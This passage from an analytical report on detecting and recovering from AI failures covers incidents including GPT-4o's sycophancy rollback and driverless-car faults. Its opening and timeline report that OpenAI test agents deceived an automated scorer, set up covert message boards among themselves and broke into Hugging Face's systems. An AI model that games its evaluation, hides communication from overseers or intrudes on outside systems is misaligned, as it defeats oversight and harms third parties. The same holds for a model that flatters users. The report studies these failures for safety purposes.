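Persuasion between agents explains only part of this growth. Many of the newcomers came from more groups of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Many agents had also been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they had the same reason to look for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents spent most of their effort on deceiving the automated scorer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

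OpenAI gives most of the dates for its response in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about an earlier run. Staff connect the activity to the test and advise that the run can continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find evidence that agents have broken into an internal service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | The tests resume after OpenAI has made changes. |
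| 8 July | Agents start the new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about suspicious activity. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible. |

The decisive alert came 11 days after the first message and six days after the break-in had ended. It then took about a day to find out whose agents were responsible. Even an instant diagnosis on 19 July would have been too late to prevent any of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer two days before the alert to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

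Hugging Face noticed its intrusion much sooner, within about four days of the start of the attack. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection to earlier that week. The company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools, and could respond without access to the attacking models or knowing who ran them.

The opacity of OpenAI's models explains little of the delay in detection. The agents wrote messages to one another and reasoned in words. OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had switched some safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

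### Reuse as training data or records

Faults spread more slowly when developers train new models on the behaviour of old ones, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. The Hugging Face incident may include another example. In May 2026, agents in training started leaving notes for one another through the same internal service, and an internal team noticed this around the end of the month. Agents started the new board in July, about eight weeks after the first known notes. Some of these agents came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed.

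OpenAI changed the service's access rules on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. If they had learned the habit in training, the company had fixed the software but not the model. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the agents in May had found each other without an earlier board to learn from, and agents with impossible tasks might have done the same in July.

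Wrong outputs can do harm for even longer when institutions store them as records and act on them. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) discusses Horizon, an accounting system the UK Post Office used from 1999. Its false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices. Horizon was ordinary software, not a learned component, so programmers could in principle have found the faults by reading the code. But the Post Office treated the accounts as true, and the failure continued for years.

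### How long failures stay silent

Paul and Nandy classed 51 per cent of their incidents as silent failures, in which the system kept producing output that passed all the automatic checks but was wrong. People took an average of 4.2 days to notice these failures and 12 minutes to notice crashes, a difference of about 500 times.

One company's system found documents by converting documents and questions into lists of numbers and comparing them. A scheduled job changed the model that converted the documents, but not the one that converted the questions, and the average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system still returned documents, and a language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones for nine days, until a user complained. Another system gave much worse answers for eleven days after someone rebuilt its index.

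Engineers could have found the cause of the nine-day failure in the system's settings, but they didn't look because the fluent answers gave them no reason to. Paul and Nandy added a check to their own test system that flags when average similarity falls below 0.62. A check with that threshold would probably have caught the company's fault almost at once, although each system needs its own threshold.

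The averages come from a limited sample of open-source reports, mostly from users of two frameworks, and company reports from a small number of organisations. Because the 4.2 days is a mean, a few very long cases may account for much of it. But the sample includes only incidents with a documented cause, so it leaves out every failure that nobody noticed or explained.

Bajaj reaches a similar proportion from different sources. She formally defines a failure as silent if all the measurements that operators have in place give values indistinguishable from those of a healthy system. She separates cases in which a suitable monitor was possible but absent from cases in which no available signal could have revealed the fault. Operators can fix the first kind by adding a monitor, but the second requires a new source of information, such as people judging the outputs.

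She collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators, company reports, academic papers and the press, and classed 19 of them (53 per cent) as silent.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers running out of memory | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration of the model with prompts, documents or tools | 10 | 40% | 2 days |
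| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 62% | 3 days |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 50% | 5 days |
| Evaluation, where the tests themselves are faulty | 5 | 100% | 30 days |

Unlike most infrastructure failures, a change in a model's behaviour may produce no errors that ordinary monitoring can detect. In March 2023, developers using GPT-4 noticed that it had started to follow instructions and write code differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Bajaj estimates that forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began.

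These figures are rough. Four or five incidents are too few for a reliable median, and incidents that reach a court or regulator are unusually serious. The sample also includes Horizon, which is not a learned system. Faulty evaluations are silent by definition, so their 100 per cent figure is not an empirical finding.

The label "silent" is also applied unevenly. Bajaj describes silent failures as ones that people find weeks or months later. But 8 of the 13 safety and compliance incidents were silent, and half of the 13 were found within three days, so at least two silent failures were found that quickly. A second engineer classified 20 incidents and agreed with her on all of them, but this checked the failure types, not the detection times.

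### Where diagnosis time decides the outcome

In the basic condition for recovery, an hour saved on detection counts as much as an hour saved on diagnosis. With silent failures, there are usually more hours to save on detection. Kuaishou's AI investigator, for example, cut the average time to locate a cause by about 40 minutes, which is less than 1 per cent of 4.2 days.

Automatic quality checks could save far more time. In Paul and Nandy's tests, checks between components caught 73 per cent of silent failures before they affected users. If the checks did as well in real systems, and people still took 4.2 days to notice the rest, the average detection time would fall to about 27 hours. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the failures that get past the checks are likely to be the hardest to notice.

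Faster detection doesn't make diagnosis irrelevant. Let *T* be detection time, *A* action time and *W* the recovery window. Suppose that diagnosis would take *D*r with a readable component and *D*o with an opaque one. Opacity costs people their chance to recover only if

*T* + *D*r + *A* < *W* ≤ *T* + *D*o + *A*

If the window is shorter than this range, people don't recover in time even with readable code, but if it is longer, they recover despite the slow diagnosis.

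Suppose diagnosis takes 1 hour with readable code and 120 hours with an opaque network, the slower figure from the earlier worked example. Suppose also that action takes 1 hour and detection takes the average times from Paul and Nandy.

| Failure | Too late in either case | Opacity decides | In time in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, noticed after 12 minutes | window up to 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours to 5.1 days | over 5.1 days |
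| Silent failure, noticed after 4.2 days | window up to 4.3 days | 4.3 to 9.2 days | over 9.2 days |

The range of windows in which opacity decides the outcome is about five days wide in both rows, but it covers longer windows when the failure is silent. With a window of three days, opacity decides the outcome after a crash but makes no difference after a silent failure, because people notice too late anyway. With a window of seven days, the team has time for even a slow diagnosis after a crash, but it can recover from a silent failure only if the diagnosis is quick. If diagnosing the network took three months, opacity could decide the outcome for windows of up to about three months in either row.

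The deletions at PocketOS and by Claude Code happened too fast to fall in this range. The software behind the nine-day search failure and Horizon was readable, but those failures lasted because people did not recognise that anything was wrong.

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to the middle range. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack began, and staff then found that agents were using an improvised message board. If engineers could have read in the model's weights that it had learned to seek out such channels, they would have had a strong reason not to restart the tests on 7 July. But they could already have acted on what staff had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

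## Can a failure be corrected before it is understood?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flawed version of ChatGPT's model about five days after the release began. Three days later, the company still had only an "early assessment" of what had gone wrong. A failure can therefore sometimes be mitigated before it is diagnosed, but mitigation still requires some knowledge, which people can also be slow to get.

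### Three levels of knowledge

People can know three things about a failure, and each allows a different response.

| What people know | What they can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong (detection) | Stop everything | Kill switches, trading halts |
| Which part to withdraw (localisation) | Replace, bypass or restrict that part | Rollback, fallback, blocking a user |
| Why that part failed (diagnosis) | Remove the fault | Correcting a reward and retraining |

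For a mitigation that needs only localisation, the basic condition for recovery becomes

detection time + localisation time + action time < *W*

Opacity affects this condition much less than the original one. Engineers can replace all of a network's weights with an earlier version without being able to interpret either set. They need to interpret the weights only if they want to keep the network and remove one behaviour.

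People who know less about a failure usually have to withdraw more of the service to stop it. If they know only that a service is giving harmful answers, they can shut it down, which also stops its useful work. If they know which version of the model is responsible, they can replace that version and keep the service running. Slow diagnosis may then reduce the useful service they can provide without preventing them from recovering.

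### The sycophancy rollback

The flawed version was an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
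|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update. |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users. Staff spend the next two days monitoring early use and feedback. |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff can see that the model's behaviour is not acceptable. Late that night they change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives, to reduce the harm quickly. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
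| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its early assessment of the cause. |

Localising the failure took almost no time, because OpenAI had just released one new version and the trouble had started with it. For Sunday night's change, staff needed to know only what the model was doing wrong, so they could instruct it to stop.

Diagnosis was harder because the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company suspected that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Engineers would need eight versions of the model to test every combination of even three changes, and OpenAI had only two of them.

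A faster diagnosis would probably not have ended the failure sooner. Engineers would still have had to retrain and test the model, whereas the rollback took a day. OpenAI spent that day keeping the service stable. Earlier detection would have helped much more. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns and later called that the wrong decision.

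The rollback could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice, and it left the fault in the training process. OpenAI was still testing fixes after restoring the earlier version. If engineers had trained the next update with the same mixture of rewards, the sycophancy might have returned, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5.

### When people withdraw the wrong part

OpenAI had an intact earlier version without the fault and an obvious likely cause, but Anthropic had no obvious likely cause when Claude Code got worse. Anthropic could have undone the faulty change fairly quickly once staff knew which one it was, so the delay came as much from finding the change as from working out what was wrong.

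The attack on Hugging Face more strongly supports the premise that people must understand a failure before they can correct it. OpenAI's staff closed the channel that the agents were using and resumed the tests, but the agents soon found another. The staff may have done this because they did not understand why the agents were looking for a channel at all.

Even so, staff could have prevented the attack without that understanding by keeping the tests suspended. A broad mitigation like this doesn't require people to have located the failure correctly, as a narrow one does, but someone must be willing to accept its drawbacks.

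### How engineers end incidents in AI services

Two studies of incidents at Microsoft show how often engineers rely on mitigation without repair. In the larger, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Chen, Yan and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, from June 2020 to February 2024, and the same number from other cloud services. To study causes and fixes, they sorted by hand a smaller set of severe incidents, choosing only those with a detailed root-cause analysis.

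Engineers took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate incidents in AI services as in other services, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65. Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3 per cent of the AI incidents and 13.7 per cent of the others. The monitors on AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0 per cent compared with 3.8 per cent.

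Chen and colleagues attribute part of the extra time to diagnosis, because the same bad output can come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, a code bug or misuse. But the AI services were also new, with nearly half still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Engineers ended incidents faster when they had a written troubleshooting guide, which suggests some of the delay came from a lack of preparation.

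Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of the severe AI incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 per cent by changing code. They ended most of them in quicker ways, or the service recovered by itself:

| How the incident ended | Share |
|---|---|
| Improvised fix | 22.4% |
| Recovery without intervention | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Change of settings | 13.0% |
| Adding, restarting or bypassing machines | 12.1% |
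| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Change of code | 7.6% |

Engineers improvised when they did not understand the root cause well and had to relieve the symptom first. In one case, a single customer's requests were overloading a service, so engineers temporarily limited that customer's request rate. Improvised fixes, rollbacks and spontaneous recoveries together account for 57 per cent of the incidents. This is a rough estimate of the share that could have ended without a full diagnosis, because the figures do not show what engineers knew when they acted.

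Improvised fixes ended 54.7 per cent of incidents in other cloud services, more than twice the share in AI services, which also supports the argument from slow diagnosis. Chen and colleagues think AI services needed slower and more elaborate fixes because the services were at an early stage. If improvised fixes remain less common in AI services as they mature, slow diagnosis will do more damage there than elsewhere.

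Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined all 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft platform for running AI models between April and June 2025 and recorded the first action that worked for each. Engineers needed a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings, in 28 per cent of cases. In 48 per cent they only monitored the problem, often because it was temporary. In most of the rest they added capacity, restarted machines or sent requests elsewhere. About 96 per cent of incidents affected only one endpoint, so most did not spread far even when they lasted a long time.

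Some incidents lasted for days. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, gives the time from the start of an incident to its mitigation. The last column of the table below estimates how often this time would exceed a 24-hour recovery window, assuming a lognormal distribution as in the earlier worked example.

| Month in 2025 | Median | 75th percentile | Estimated chance of exceeding 24 hours |
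|---|---|---|---|
| April | 8 hours | 32 hours | 30% |
| May | 7 hours | 49 hours | 33% |
| June | 6 hours | 12 hours | 9% |

The typical incident was only slightly shorter in June than in May, but the estimated risk fell by almost three quarters because there were fewer very long incidents. The slowest 25% of incidents took at least 32 hours in April and 49 in May. Hotfixes contributed to these long times because engineers had to test each change before releasing it. Restarts and rerouting were faster, but the comparison favours them because engineers used hotfixes for problems that automation could not solve.

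Monitors detected 74 per cent of the 156 incidents, but people still made most of the decisions about mitigation. Even when an incident needed no action, someone had to confirm this. Better automation could therefore shorten many incidents without making diagnosis more accurate.

Neither study measures the effect of opaque weights. Chen and colleagues trace 27.2 per cent of severe incidents to infrastructure, 24.5 per cent to settings, 21.5 per cent to code, and the rest to customers' misuse or operators' mistakes. They have no category for faults that training introduced into a model. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5 per cent of incidents, but a broken graphics processor can also produce nonsense text. In the other study, 60 per cent of incidents began in the software that runs the models, mostly because requests timed out or resources ran out. Another 20 per cent came from infrastructure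 and 16 per cent from model settings.

The engineers in these studies could therefore inspect the faulty part in nearly every case, yet they often ended the incident without repairing it. This is good evidence that operators prefer quick mitigation even when they could find the cause. It doesn't show how often quick mitigation would work on a fault in a learned component's weights.

### Reactor procedures that start from symptoms

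Reactor operators changed their procedures after Three Mile Island so that they could act before diagnosing an accident. Until then, workers had to identify the cause to know which steps to follow (Lochbaum, 2016, *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*). Even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment they needed had failed.

These older procedures are called *event-oriented*. The plant's safety report listed events that could start an accident, and each had its own procedure. IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) gives two main reasons for the change. The list mostly covered single events, while real accidents could combine several failures with unexpected conditions and mistakes by the crew. Crews could also misidentify the event and follow the wrong procedure.

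Writing more event procedures would have helped little, because failures can combine in so many ways. Ten faults, each of which may be present or absent, have 1,024 possible combinations, even ignoring the order in which they occur. A crew that only needs to know whether each of three safety functions is working has eight possible states to distinguish.

Engineers in different countries developed three versions of this idea, none of which requires the crew to reconstruct how the accident began. *Symptom-oriented* procedures connect each abnormal measurement directly to an action. For example, a crew might add water when the level is low, whether a pipe has burst or a valve has stuck. *Function-oriented* procedures combine all the measurements that concern one safety function, such as removing heat from the reactor. *State-oriented* procedures combine the measurements for every function to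 work out the condition of the whole plant.

Crews still diagnose the event, but they can act before they finish. The IAEA advises them to protect a threatened safety function first, even if their action is not the best one for the event. Once the function is safe and they know more, they can choose the best way to recover. Swain and Guttmann expected one crew in ten to have no diagnosis after ten minutes. With a symptom-oriented procedure, even that crew can already be cooling the reactor by then.

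Many plants use both kinds of procedure, because event-oriented ones give the best actions when the diagnosis is right. In one country, the crew follows the event-oriented procedure while a technical adviser monitors the overall state of the plant. If the state crosses a set limit, the adviser orders the crew to switch to the other kind. The two kinds can contradict each other, so the IAEA recommends that restoring a critical safety function always take priority.

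A company could write similar rules for AI agents, such as suspending any agent that deletes files faster than a set rate or contacts a computer outside its test network, and investigating afterwards. Such rules would suit some of the fast failures described earlier, in which the harmful action was easy to recognise even though its cause was not.

The method depends on having a short list of functions that must keep working and instruments to measure them, and reactor engineers have both. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list, since it can do harm in many dissimilar ways. Symptom-oriented procedures can't help with a silent failure, because no measurement looks abnormal. Better procedures also can't fully make up for an instrument that measures the wrong thing, like the valve light at Three Mile Island.

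### A simple controller that takes over

When people have no time even to follow a procedure, engineers can build the response into the machine. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a design called *Simplex*, in which a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system and a simple, verified controller can take over.

Sha illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but unverified, and the other is slow but proven correct. A small verified checker prevents the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items, and tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final answer is correct regardless of how the fast program works.

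Commands to a machine are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell in advance whether a command is right. Simplex checks whether the simple controller will still be able to keep the machine safe if it carries out the command, which is easier to determine. If so, the command goes ahead; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and performs better in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 that engineers have understood for decades. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

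*Runtime assurance* refers to systems that check an unverified controller while it runs and override unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. The *safe set* contains only those from which a backup controller can keep anything from going wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time.

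For a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall, with maximum braking *a*, the safe set contains the states where

*v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

The switching rule lets the main controller drive while the car is inside this set by some margin, and applies the brakes when it gets close to the edge. The margin must cover any delay *t* before the brakes act, during which the car keeps moving:

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

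The car needs about 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second when braking at 8 metres per second squared. An automatic switch that takes a tenth of a second adds 3 metres. A driver who spent ten seconds working out why the controller was steering towards the wall would add 300 metres.

The guarantee holds if the car starts inside the safe set, the backup can keep it there, and the monitor measures the car's true state and switches in time. Sha adds that faults in the main controller must not be able to corrupt the backup. None of these conditions depends on how the main controller works, so if they hold, an opaque network is no more dangerous here than readable code. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the safety mechanism becomes no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change that controller.

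The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery didn't require a diagnosis of why the pilot had stopped flying.

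Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used the same design to keep a mobile robot safe, both when they introduced faults and when a learned controller, trained to imitate examples, was steering (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). The learned controller can act freely only where engineers have certified that a backup can recover. Jäger and colleagues enlarge this region by choosing between several backups according to the situation.

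The backup can itself be hard to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup's safety while the system runs instead of proving it in advance. In one case study, they prove that neural networks controlling groups of F-16s avoid collisions even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands.

Taking over from a faulty controller does not repair it. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently, so the system loses the better performance that justified the complex controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by retraining the neural controller while the system runs and then letting it take over again. This makes the controller safer without anyone having to explain its original mistake. Like the automated alignment work at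 Anthropic, it suggests that engineers can sometimes repair a system without a full diagnosis, provided they can recognise bad behaviour and train against it.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to attack. Its guarantees come from a mathematical model and no longer hold if the real machine differs too much from that model. For complicated systems, engineers may be unable to calculate the safe set, or may find only a small part of it and have to restrict the main controller more than necessary.

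These problems become harder with the large, general models that developers now put into cars, drones and robots. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose letting such a model suggest actions while a monitor and a verified controller decide whether it may carry them out. But someone must turn an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" into conditions that a machine can check. The monitor also needs an accurate picture of the surroundings. If the network that interprets camera images misses a pedestrian, the monitor may approve an unsafe action even though it applies its rules correctly.

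For chatbots and most office work, nobody has a simple, verified replacement. The earlier version of GPT-4o could take over because it did the same job and had behaved acceptably, but no one had proved it safe. A rollback therefore gives much weaker assurance than Simplex, although it needs far less preparation. A fallback can also cause harm if it is less capable than the component it replaces.

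### Correcting models after release

In 2023, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed that AI companies prepare such responses before they need them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on a model after release:

- block particular users, or allow only approved ones;
- limit how often people or programs can use the model;
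- remove or filter some of its abilities;
- prohibit certain uses, such as ones where a failure could cause serious injury;
- shut the model down.

Developers can combine these restrictions to avoid a complete shutdown. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, criminals use AI agents to steal trade secrets. The developer doesn't yet know who they are, so it limits how many requests each customer can send per hour, but exempts emergency services and other approved customers. It removes the limit months later, after it has identified the criminals and added more specific protections.

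The full process has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery with follow-up. O'Brien and colleagues put root-cause analysis in the last stage, after the company has contained the harm. During preparation, companies should decide which signs will trigger a response, who can order it and what customers can use instead. Some restrictions should start automatically, because a failure may spread too fast for people to decide.

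O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence on a model to be the main obstacle to withdrawing it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made up false information, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. A company may hesitate to withdraw a model that runs thousands of customers' applications, especially if those customers could move to a less cautious competitor. Rolling back to an earlier version disrupts customers less, but it only works if that version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that companies may have to withdraw earlier versions too when they can't tell whether those versions have the same fault.

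Developers have since used several of these measures. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, retired ChatGPT's "Nerdy" setting and told Codex not to mention goblins. Anthropic reversed two of its changes to Claude Code. By July 2026, OpenAI also had leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, much as O'Brien and colleagues had recommended. This did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

Triggers set in advance are harder to find in practice. In its account of the sycophancy rollback, OpenAI mentions no preset threshold. Staff watched the model for two days and judged that its behaviour was not good enough. Most of the changes the company promised afterwards were meant to detect problems earlier. It planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even without precise measurements.

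These measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, other people can run copies on their own computers, and the developer can't restrict those copies or roll them back. It can release a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but each operator decides whether to switch, so the developer may be unable to stop the failure even if it knows exactly what is wrong.

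## When does slow diagnosis cost a moderately coupled system its recovery window?

Slow diagnosis costs a moderately coupled system its recovery window when people have no safe action they can take without a diagnosis. In such a system, a failure takes hours to months to do serious damage. People have some slack, such as spare staff or time, and can replace some of the failing parts. Hospitals, taxi fleets and companies that train a new model every few months are often like this. Their staff can usually roll back, switch to a substitute or stop the service while they look for the cause, unless one of these conditions holds:

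- The safe response depends on reading the situation correctly.
- An unexplained fault returns after an apparent fix.
- Operators cannot or will not withdraw the service during the search.
- No earlier version is free of the fault.
- The effects have already left the system.
- The available substitutes share the fault.

### A fallback that needed the right reading

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged an injured woman about 20 feet during a manoeuvre meant to make it safer. The taxi's operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate and published the analysis with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

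The woman was crossing the road against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It started to brake in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

| Seconds after the impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detects a collision but wrongly places the woman at the car's side. |
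| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car. |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel has turned by a different amount from the others, and starts to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

The software chose its response partly by where the car had been hit, which it inferred from the positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop, but after this kind of side impact it was designed to pull over, out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not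 recognise this because of an error in its map.

The car stopped after 20 feet because a check detected a symptom, the mismatch between its wheels, but the software never recognised that someone was underneath. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Engineers call the intended result of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. After a collision, the paper recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff before moving.

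It is unclear how much the opacity of learned components contributed. The car used a deep-learning model to predict how people and vehicles would move, but Exponent attributes the dragging to the collision detection and the map. The published version omits most details of how the collision detection worked. Exponent also relied on Cruise's data, and Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants.

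The time needed for diagnosis depended on the question:

- **Had the car moved after the impact?** An engineer told colleagues that it had, and that the woman was underneath, at 3:45 a.m., a little over six hours after the crash. Remote staff had connected while the car was still moving, but nobody had passed this information on.
- **How had it moved?** Engineers presented a detailed analysis about 14 and a half hours after the crash.
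- **Could it happen again?** Cruise took three weeks to search its driving records and run simulations.
- **What was the root cause, according to outside engineers?** Exponent dated its analysis 12 December, 71 days after the crash.

None of these answers could have helped the woman, because the software had less than two seconds to choose correctly. The rest of the fleet had a much longer window. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At the estimated rate, another five million miles would be expected to produce 0.05 to 0.5 more such collisions.

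If that estimate is right, the three-week analysis added little risk. But the day after the crash, before they had the estimate, managers decided to keep the fleet running. Engineers had asked whether to ground the cars until they had a fix, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case".

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging when they met. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later and recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November. The chief executive left, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

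The same difficulty can arise even when people have weeks to act. Suppose a factory's ordering model suddenly requests ten times the usual amount of a component. Buyers should cancel the order if the model is wrong, but if it has detected signs of a coming shortage, cancelling could halt production a month later. Neither choice is safe in both cases, so the buyers need at least a partial diagnosis before they act.

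### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had months to correct a fault, but violations continued after it announced a fix. Its cars slowed or stopped for school buses that were loading or unloading children, then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, and a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, that listed 19 more.

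The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin district that it had updated its software, but five of the 19 violations came after that. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to the district's letter as quoted by Government Technology.

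Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). The formal recall, which covered that update, followed in December. By then, Austin had issued Waymo a twentieth citation, on 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

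At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed.

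In that case the software had the right fallback, which was to stop and ask a person, but the person misread the scene. The November update may therefore have repaired one fault and left others that produce the same violation, or it may not have worked. Counting violations cannot show which happened.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It did so because most of the reported incidents happened after the 17 November update, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. The inquiry will assess that update and look for the cause or causes of the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo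 pour des infractions*. More than 13 months after the Atlanta case, NHTSA still does not have a full diagnosis, although the violations may have stopped.

It is hard to say whether the window stayed open. One car's error does not cause another car to pass a bus, so the failure did not spread as a blackout does. But the cars shared the software, and each violation was a new chance to hit a child. If *p* is the chance that one violation causes a serious injury, the chance of at least one injury in *n* violations is

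1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* were one in 1,000, which is only an assumption, the 24 violations in Austin would have carried a 2.4 per cent risk, and ten times as many would have carried a 21 per cent risk. The recovery window for a fault like this has no fixed end, but each week spent searching for the cause adds risk while the service runs. None of these reports mentions a child hurt by a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, so the company may still have been able to recover from this fault partly because of luck. In a separate case that NHTSA began investigating in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, Claims Journal reports.

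Waymo could have removed most of this risk in Austin without diagnosing the cause. The school district asked it to stop driving on school-day mornings and afternoons, when children used the buses, but Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. Waymo would have lost some journeys under a partial suspension, but the suspension would have worked whether the cause was the software, the remote staff or both.

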